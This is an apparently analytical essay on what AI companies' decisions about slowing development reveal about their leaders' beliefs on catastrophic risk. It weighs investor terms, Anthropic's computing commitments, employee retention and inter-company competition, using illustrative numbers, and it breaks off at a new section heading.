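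A company's conduct reveals the most about its chief executive in the cases of Musk and Zuckerberg, because no director or stockholder can make them keep building AI. Zuckerberg's conduct conflicts little with his public statements, since he has not warned of catastrophe as Musk has, and in 2017 he called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Because Musk controls the company that builds the models, its conduct is good evidence of what he prefers. It is weaker evidence of what he believes about the risk, because he has said that he might not press a stop button even if he had one.

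The inference is weakest for Hassabis, for whom a low value of *d* is most realistic. Amodei and Altman fall in between. For each, the answer depends heavily on whether the directors, founders and employees who support him now would still do so if he tried to stop.

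## Investors, cloud partners and spending commitments

Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, but none of them appoints the board of the company it backs. They still have influence because a frontier developer needs more money and chips than it can produce itself. A chief executive who wants to slow down has to persuade the board and make sure the company can keep paying its bills. Anthropic's published figures suggest that it could afford a delay of several months fairly easily. It could afford to stop for years only if its customers kept paying for an ageing model.

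### Influence without votes

A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money from investors. They can influence it without making threats, because they will pay less for each share if they expect slower growth. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion, according to Hindustan Times. That money bought about 7% of the company, but at the February valuation it would have bought about 17%, and the larger share would have come mostly from the holdings of founders, employees and earlier investors. A chief executive who paused training in March would have risked giving up something like those extra 10 percentage points.

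Investors can also make their money conditional on a company's expansion. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing in instalments of $5 billion, and it releases each one when Anthropic reaches a specified level of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*.

A deal with Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, penalises slow growth more directly. Anthropic can pay some of its equipment rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could then convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so each $100 of debt would buy about $118 of shares.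 A delay that reduced Anthropic's sales enough could trigger both penalties.

Data centre operators have another kind of influence. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its computing power, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's Claude models. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through these three companies, all of which develop competing models.

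It isn't clear that Anthropic's cloud partners would use this influence to oppose a delay. A supplier with a guaranteed minimum gets paid whether or not Anthropic trains a new model, and as a competitor it might welcome the pause. But as an investor and reseller, it would lose money if Claude fell behind. Anthropic told investors that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

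### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic described its largest computing contracts in its October 2026 prospectus but left the total blank. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the named deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion, the source of the widely quoted figure of roughly $800 billion. The sum includes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

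| Supplier | Amount in the October filing | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
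| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

The amounts include minimums, ceilings and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating one such total, MarketWatch's $807 billion, as fixed debt. Anthropic has to pay Amazon the difference if it uses less than $110 billion of services by April 2036. The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is the most Anthropic might spend, and it can leave the agreement long before it reaches that amount.

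Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in commitments a week later, in an amended filing on 2 November. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that this leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed price. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

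Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is in deals that can already be terminated or that depend on a supplier first obtaining finance, buildings or permits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculate that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that amount after September 2027.

The SpaceX contract is also unusual because SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, runs a rival AI developer and has himself warned about the dangers of AI. Under the terms SpaceX published in May, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month (Willison, 2026). By October, the monthly payment at full capacity had risen to about $3.1 billion. SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Either side can end the contract with 90 days'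 notice, so Musk could take these computers away from Anthropic, but SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue.

### What six weeks of delay cost

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported. At full capacity, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so the charge for six weeks is:

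$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ 52 × 6 ≈ $4.3 billion

This figure is what Anthropic pays for these computers over six weeks, not the cost of the delay, because Anthropic would have owed the same amount if it had started pretraining on time. The figure also slightly overstates what Anthropic paid during the delay, because it expected to reach full capacity only in December and the fees before then were lower.

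Anthropic could also use the computers for other work, because it treats its computing power as one pool for training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of the computing bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it could earn money by serving them with any capacity the postponed run left free.

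The delay could also save money. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, for much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that these purchases and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations were the main reasons for the quarter's loss. If the delay let Anthropic buy less of this expensive capacity, part of the saving would offset what it lost by waiting.

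The real cost of a delay is roughly:

profit lost because the new model arrives later − value of the freed computers in other uses − spending avoided

The contract payment doesn't appear in this formula, but because it is fixed, it leaves the company less room for error. A company that could shrink its computing bill as sales fell would survive a badly timed delay more easily than one that owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft the same minimum regardless. A leader might therefore reasonably worry about a long delay even though the contracts add nothing to the cost of each week of delay.

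### How long a model has to earn back its cost

The lost profit depends on how long customers will pay for a model before they prefer something newer. In a 2025 interview with John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Amodei gave an example in round numbers. A developer spends $100 million on training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. That year it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the developer spends $10 billion on the one after that. Each model makes a profit, but the company loses more every year because it is also paying for a larger successor.

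The arrangement works only if each model earns enough before it becomes outdated, which happens quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and had replaced it with Opus 5.5 by September. It released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These dates understate the time available to recover the cost of pretraining, since a developer can build several versions from one pretraining run and spread its cost over all of them.

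Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $6 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month after the cost of running it for customers. Rivals will overtake it nine months after its planned release date. If the developer releases it on time, the model brings in $9 billion by then, for a profit of $3 billion. If the developer releases it six weeks late and the rivals keep to their schedule, the model brings in $7.5 billion, for a profit of $1.5 billion. The delay shortens the earning period by a sixth but halves the profit.

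A loss of $1.5 billion is close to the worst case. The developer's previous model keeps selling during the six-week delay, and if it brings in $600 million a month, the loss falls to $0.6 billion. The loss is smaller still if the extra work improves the new model or if rivals are late too. Anthropic also postponed its run before pretraining began, so it put off much of the spending along with the income, whereas a company that holds back a finished model has already spent the money.

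In the first half of 2026, revenue from Anthropic's current models contributed substantially to the cost of developing the next ones. Tom's Hardware calculates that 66% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue, or about $10.8 billion, was left after the cost of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. Computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion. Salaries and other expenses exceeded what remained, and the company made an operating loss of $693 million. On these figures, a failed model would have hurt the company, but one late model would not have ruined it.

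### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In the October 2025 recapitalisation it received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, and it was still the largest shareholder in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI has raised more money since the recapitalisation, so the percentage is probably lower now. Under the October terms that OpenAI published, Microsoft may also pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with other partners, so it is free to compete with OpenAI.

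Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract in April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others. OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider, although its products normally have to appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Irish Times' source put the share at 20%.

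A company can delay a model more easily when it owes a partner a share of revenue than when it owes a fixed minimum. If OpenAI holds back a model and sells $1 billion less, it also pays Microsoft $200 million less, unless its payments would have reached the cap anyway. The money is still important to Microsoft, which recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*).

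The April deal also removed the "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. Without that financial risk, Microsoft is probably a little more comfortable with rapid progress at OpenAI, though nobody has shown that the old clause ever slowed anything down.

Microsoft's influence before April came from its contract as much as from its shares. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft considered suing for breach of contract after OpenAI arranged a $50 billion deal with Amazon. OpenAI then gave Microsoft certainty about its licence and revenue share in return for freedom to use other clouds. Altman can now turn to more suppliers, so he depends less on Microsoft than he did in November 2023, when its job offers helped him return to OpenAI.

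#### Money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI's other investors tied their funding to a change in the company's legal form. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

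SoftBank could not order OpenAI to restructure, but it made keeping the old structure cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. A leader who cared about the nonprofit's mission and needed the money could have agreed to the same restructuring as one who had lost interest in the mission, so an outsider could not tell from the result alone whether Altman had lost interest. The investors did not get everything they might have wanted, since the nonprofit kept control and the attorneys general obtained the rule on safety decisions.

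OpenAI's plans for computing power are even larger than Anthropic's by some measures, but outsiders know less about which parts are binding. The October 2025 agreement included a commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Soon afterwards Altman said the company's commitments totaled about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend roughly $600 billion on computing by 2030. Because the two totals cover different periods, OpenAI may not have cut its plans by more than half, but the gap suggests that a headline commitment can include a good deal of spending that a company is free to postpone. OpenAI also expects to share the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion project, with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, according to CNA.

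OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing until 2027, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes. It has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's, so nobody outside the company can properly check whether Altman could afford a long pause. Pichai and Zuckerberg need outside funding much less, because Alphabet and Meta make large profits from advertising.

### Pressure to meet earnings expectations

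Analysts also publish forecasts of listed companies' quarterly earnings, and a company's share price often falls when it misses them. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives in the United States and interviewed another 20 about what they would do to avoid missing a forecast.

Of the executives surveyed, 78% said they would give up some long-term value for smoother earnings, although most of these would accept only a small sacrifice. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. The executives said they wanted to keep the market's confidence, protect the share price and preserve their own reputations.

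So well-informed managers often make decisions they consider bad for the company in the long run. A company's conduct can therefore be a poor guide even to its managers' beliefs about profit, and presumably a worse one to their beliefs about catastrophe. But this evidence comes from a questionnaire answered mostly by finance chiefs at ordinary companies, and sacrificing a little value is very different from accepting a serious risk of disaster.

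It is also unclear which way this pressure would push an AI company. The executives preferred to cut spending such as research, and at Anthropic research and training take most of the computing power, so Amodei could improve next quarter's profit by training less. But investors in a company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year probably care more about sales than about a small quarterly loss, and an early release would help sales. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether profit or sales matters more to its investors. Disappointed investors can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders.

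### How much Anthropic could afford

Anthropic's strategic investors have few formal rights for the size of their investments. Most hold non-voting Class N shares. Amazon has invested $13 billion, but the terms cap its stake at 12% and give it neither a board seat nor the right to send an observer. It can refuse to lend more when Anthropic misses a capacity target, but it cannot vote to stop Anthropic from delaying a model.

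Anthropic also held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that the company had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Before the listing, it expected to receive another $84.6 billion from the share offering and a private sale of shares to business partners. Its cash, short-term investments and expected proceeds total about $217 billion, three times what it owes under its computing commitments in the year to September 2027. It is therefore implausible that the bills prevented a six-week delay.

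A halt of several years would be much harder. Infobae puts the commitments due by the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion. After using all $217 billion of its cash, Anthropic would still need about $231 billion over four and a quarter years, or $54 billion a year. Its revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $68 billion a year, which must also cover salaries, partners' fees and other costs. The company could just about pay for its computers if customers kept spending at the same rate for four years on models that no longer improved. That is unlikely while rivals release better ones. Anthropic could improve its chances by leaving the SpaceX contract and selling capacity it no longer needed, but it would still probably have to renegotiate with its suppliers or find new investors.

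Financial pressure therefore barely reduces Amodei's discretion over a short delay, but greatly reduces it over a permanent halt. It also changes what a worried leader might want. Someone who thought that stopping would bankrupt Anthropic and hand its computers to a rival might carry on even with complete control of the company. In the earlier formula, this raises *a*, the chance that a worried leader prefers to continue. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has nonetheless given up revenue or parts of its lead "at many points". If Anthropic has made those sacrifices, its investors have already tolerated some restraint.

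Investors bought about $81.3 billion of Anthropic shares in November even though the prospectus warned of catastrophic risk. Many probably gave the warning little weight. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Investors may therefore have agreed to less restraint than the warning alone would suggest.

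Anthropic now has a few opportunities to reduce its commitments without breaking a contract. Lambda, a computing provider, did not secure a building lease in time, so either company can cancel $34.9 billion of their deal. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that Anthropic said in its November filing that it did not currently intend to cancel. The first SpaceX agreement becomes cancellable in January 2027 and the second in March. Musk said in November that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and would want another 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, though IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that Anthropic has not announced such an order. Keeping a contract it is free to leave is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want than paying Amazon a minimum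 it cannot avoid. It is still ambiguous evidence about their fears, because the same computers can train a more powerful model, test an existing one for dangers or answer customers' questions.

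## The need to keep employees

Anthropic has enough cash to wait several months before training its next model, but cash won't help much if the people who know how to train it leave in the meantime. Some employees would oppose a slowdown because it would make their shares less valuable and their work less interesting. Others joined because they fear what AI might do, and they press the company to be careful. A company may therefore race or hold back because of its staff.

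### The competition for researchers

Few people have trained a frontier model. They learned much of what they know from large experiments that only a handful of companies can afford, so a newcomer can't learn it from published papers. Rivals can also hire them quickly. California courts enforce almost no contract that bars an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Meta within days. Google DeepMind has more protection in Britain, where it has reportedly barred some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year.

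In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly more than a billion in at least one case, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Microsoft reportedly hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind, and in competitive cases it offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in stock. Meta had itself lost 11 of the 14 people who wrote its 2023 paper on Llama, its main family of models.

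Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying that matching them would breach Anthropic's principles of fairness. At least two engineers reportedly left Anthropic for Meta, while several others, he said, "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

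These numbers suggest that Anthropic's staff care about more than pay, but SignalFire published them in May 2025, before Meta made its largest offers. Anthropic was also growing fast throughout the period, so its employees could have the mission, the money and the best research together. The figures don't show how many would have stayed at a company that had chosen to fall behind.

Well-known researchers continued to change employers in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic, according to The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder*. Jelani Nelson, who chairs Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science division, took leave to join as well. Researchers like these may have chosen Anthropic because it seemed careful or because it seemed to be winning. A leader who planned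 to slow down would need to know which, because those who came to be at the winning company might leave.

### How a slowdown could lead to departures

Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that when Anthropic listed in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, whose stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is nearer $18 million. Hill.com, which tracks private companies' shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees held shares worth more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and 600 more than $100 million (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*).

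Employees earn, or "vest", most of Anthropic's share awards over four years of service. Those who resign keep their vested shares and normally lose the rest. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that at the end of June 2026 the company had yet to record $23.7 billion of these awards as an expense. That is roughly $4.5 million per employee. Andrew Benson, quoted by IBTimes UK, said that employees understood what leaving Anthropic could cost them, and that very few had left as a result.

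Suppose a researcher has $20 million of vested shares and $12 million that will vest over the next three years. A rival offers her $10 million over the same period, and she turns it down. Then her chief executive announces a one-year pause, and the share price falls by a quarter. Her unvested shares are now worth $9 million, which is $1 million less than the rival's offer, so she has a financial reason to leave. She has also lost $5 million on her vested shares. That loss gives her a reason to argue against the pause but not to leave, because she bears it whether she stays or goes.

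A chief executive could make up the difference. Giving 500 essential researchers an extra $3 million each would cost $1.5 billion, about 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September. Anthropic could also pay in new shares, at the other stockholders' expense. Money is therefore a weaker constraint on keeping a small group of irreplaceable people than it seems from the size of the sums.

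Higher pay doesn't easily make up for losing access to frontier work. A researcher who has spent two years preparing a new training method wants to try it on the largest model available. If her employer won't run the experiment and a competitor will, a bonus may not keep her. She may also worry that her skills will become outdated, since the methods change every few months.

One resignation can lead to others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose one of five researchers will leave as soon as the company slows down, the second will leave once one colleague has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. Then all five leave. If the second researcher waits for two departures instead of one, only the first leaves. A leader who consults the staff beforehand could easily miss such a small difference, and might give up the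 plan to slow down for fear of departures that would never have happened.

Employees who leave take their knowledge with them. If a chief executive pauses training so that safety researchers can catch up, the pretraining team may go to a less careful rival. The rival would then speed up, and the company that paused might have less money and influence to support its safety work. A chief executive who expects this may prefer to continue training despite worrying about the risks. OpenAI employees explicitly threatened to leave in their letter of November 2023, but the possibility of departures can influence a chief executive even without such a threat.

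An industry-wide slowdown would largely avoid the problem of losing staff, because employees would have no faster laboratory to join. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company has reason to keep going unless the others stop. Fear of losing staff therefore explains a company's refusal to slow down alone much better than it explains opposition to a rule that slows every company.

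#### Do employees' fortunes always favour speed?

Employees with large vested holdings can sell some of them and become less dependent on the share price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore. An employee who has already made several million dollars from selling shares can more easily tolerate a slowdown, but can also more easily resign.

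Even unselfish employees may have a financial reason to want growth. For employees hired before 17 May 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for every share they pledge to charity, up to half of their vested holding, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Someone with $10 million of vested shares could direct $20 million to charity by pledging half of them. If the share price fell by a quarter before the charities sold, they would receive $5 million less. One Anthropic employee, however, has written publicly that neither pay nor pledged donations would count as a reason to stay or to keep quiet.

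Sam Altman has imposed a cost of this kind on his own staff by delaying their chance to sell shares on a stock exchange. In September he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing AI safety, and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. But volatile markets had led other companies to delay their listings too, so Altman may have been giving up less than it appeared.

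### What Anthropic told investors about its staff

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus listed the possible failure to retain key staff among its risks. Almost any technology company would say the same, so the warning alone is weak evidence that employees control the pace. The founders' letter in the same document is more distinctive, because in it they call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", founded in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization".

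Such a company has promised its recruits both the chance to build the best models and a safety mission, and the two can conflict. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. A company that skips a model may disappoint employees who came to build the best one, and a company that moves people from safety work to meet a launch date may disappoint those who came for the mission.

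The staff's influence may also change as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company might therefore be able to do without many of its programmers. But if a few researchers now direct thousands of AI agents, losing any one of those researchers could do more harm than before. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, which depends on choosing the right experiments.

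### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

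The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a phrase quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That headline slightly overstates the letter's request. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signatories as asking for help building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask their employers to stop training models that summer.

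Amodei signed the letter himself, and OpenAI backed it in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. It did not commit to a date or threshold.

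Employees risked little by signing a letter that their chief executive had also signed. The signatories were also a minority. Even if all 1,324 had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only a quarter of its staff, whereas more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Still, over a thousand people whose shares depend on rapid progress publicly asked for a way to slow it. A leader who proposed a coordinated slowdown could expect many of the company's researchers to support it. The letter doesn't show whether they would support a slowdown at their company alone, because it didn't propose one.

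Staff have pressed for restraint on other subjects, sometimes successfully. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military AI after Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's terms. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Signing together at least let employees of rival companies find out where the others stood.

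### Resignations over safety

Employees give up more by resigning than by signing a letter. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, so OpenAI lost a senior researcher to a competitor because of its reputation for haste.

Employees who left quietly may have had similar complaints. Until that month, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. It dropped the practice after Vox exposed it, and Altman said the company had never taken anyone's vested shares. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them and asked for protection from retaliation when they spoke about serious risks,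 according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Before then, more people probably left over safety than said so publicly.

In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). They included Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". Their reasons varied, and not all four left in protest at the speed of development.

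According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and said that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. He resigned in September, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that people at the company earnestly believe in the danger.

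Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, could resign without asking a board or an investor, yet he stays. Critics who think anyone sincerely worried about AI risk would leave must say that he is insincere, too attached to his pay, or mistaken about the good he can do there. If he could plausibly be mistaken, so could Dario Amodei, the chief executive, although a safety researcher contributes less to the AI race than the person who approves the next model.

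Safety resignations can also make a company move faster in the long run. If the most cautious employees leave and the company replaces them with less worried people, fewer employees will object to the next release. The departures may still embarrass the company into being more careful, particularly if potential recruits notice them.

### Recruits who choose a careful employer

Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls "X". When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He claims that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. If he is right, competition for researchers can spread safety practices even to companies whose leaders don't care about them. A rival's new safety team would then be only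 weak evidence that its chief executive is worried about risk, since the company may have created the team because it was short of applicants.

Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries about how it works. Candidates know Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so they may praise X to get the job, and the company they turned down may then overestimate how much X matters to researchers. Amodei also has an interest in telling the story, because it supports his argument that Anthropic improves the whole industry. His essay doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether a rival changed its policy because it lost candidates or had already planned the change.

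### Finding out which way the staff are pushing

Employees may push a company toward more caution or less, so how much its conduct reveals about its chief executive's beliefs depends on what its staff want. A decision by Amodei to postpone a training run would be stronger evidence of his beliefs about risk if his researchers had opposed it than if they had been asking for it.

Departures after that postponement are one test of whether staff push Anthropic to move faster. They probably do if pretraining researchers leave for companies that are training larger models and say that they want to do frontier work. If few leave, and applications from safety-minded candidates rise, Anthropic's leaders had more freedom to slow down than they may have feared. The share sales complicate the test, because newly rich employees may leave in early 2027 for reasons unrelated to the delay. Palazzolo's *Will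 Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the prospect of departures on the day of the listing. Whether recent recruits leave is better evidence, because they have few vested shares to sell.

A company could also use its recruitment records to compare the share of job offers accepted before and after it delays a model or weakens a safety policy, and ask candidates who decline where they went. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence than an open letter, because staff could answer without worrying what colleagues or managers thought. The best evidence for a leader's excuse would be a document from before the decision showing that the leader proposed a slower schedule and dropped it because named teams were likely to leave.

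## Pressure from rival companies and governments

Even if a chief executive's board, investors and staff would all accept a slowdown, competitors might not slow down. In that case, a worried leader and an unworried one may both keep building, so outsiders learn almost nothing about either leader's beliefs from the decision to continue. A leader's response to limits that would bind every company is better evidence. Dario Amodei has made the most detailed proposals for such limits, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have agreed with him in general terms, and Mark Zuckerberg sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. American officials have made companies hold back models and punished one company for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but President Trump opposes any binding limit on the pace of AI development.

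### A race between five companies

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five companies build frontier models and each leader measures expected losses in points. A catastrophe is a loss of 100 points, so each percentage point of risk adds one point of expected loss. A company that stops alone loses another 8 points because it gives up revenue and influence to the other four. If all five slow down together, each loses 5 points because AI's benefits arrive later but no company falls behind.

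| | All five continue | One company stops alone | All five slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, as the worried leader sees it | 30% | 29% | 10% |
| Worried leader's loss | 30 | 29 + 8 = 37 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Risk, as the unworried leader sees it | 2% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Unworried leader's loss | 2 | 1.9 + 8 = 9.9 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

If the other four will continue whatever happens, both leaders do better by continuing too. In the earlier formula, *a*, the chance that a leader prefers to continue, is then 1 for both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 even if the chief executive controls the company completely. Competition weakens the evidence by changing what a worried leader wants, while a board or an investor does so by reducing the leader's discretion.

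The two leaders respond differently to a proposal that all five slow down. The worried leader accepts because the slowdown would cut the loss from 30 points to 15, while the unworried leader refuses because it would raise the loss from 2 points to 6. Real people are less predictable, so suppose that 90% of worried leaders would accept and 20% of unworried ones. Worried leaders are then 4.5 times as likely to accept. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a leader was worried would raise it to 82% if the leader accepted and lower it to 11% if the leader refused.

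The offer has to be credible, meaning that the other companies would have to comply and someone could verify that they did. If a proposal has a 1% chance of taking effect, an unworried leader who endorses it expects to lose only 0.04 points, which a day of good publicity may outweigh. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 2 points, which gives an unworried leader a real reason to stay silent or object.

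A worried leader might also stop first, hoping the others follow. On these numbers, stopping first is worthwhile if the chance that all four follow is above about 32%. An unworried leader would never stop first. Much of the dispute is therefore about how the leader expects rivals to react, which outsiders can only guess.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

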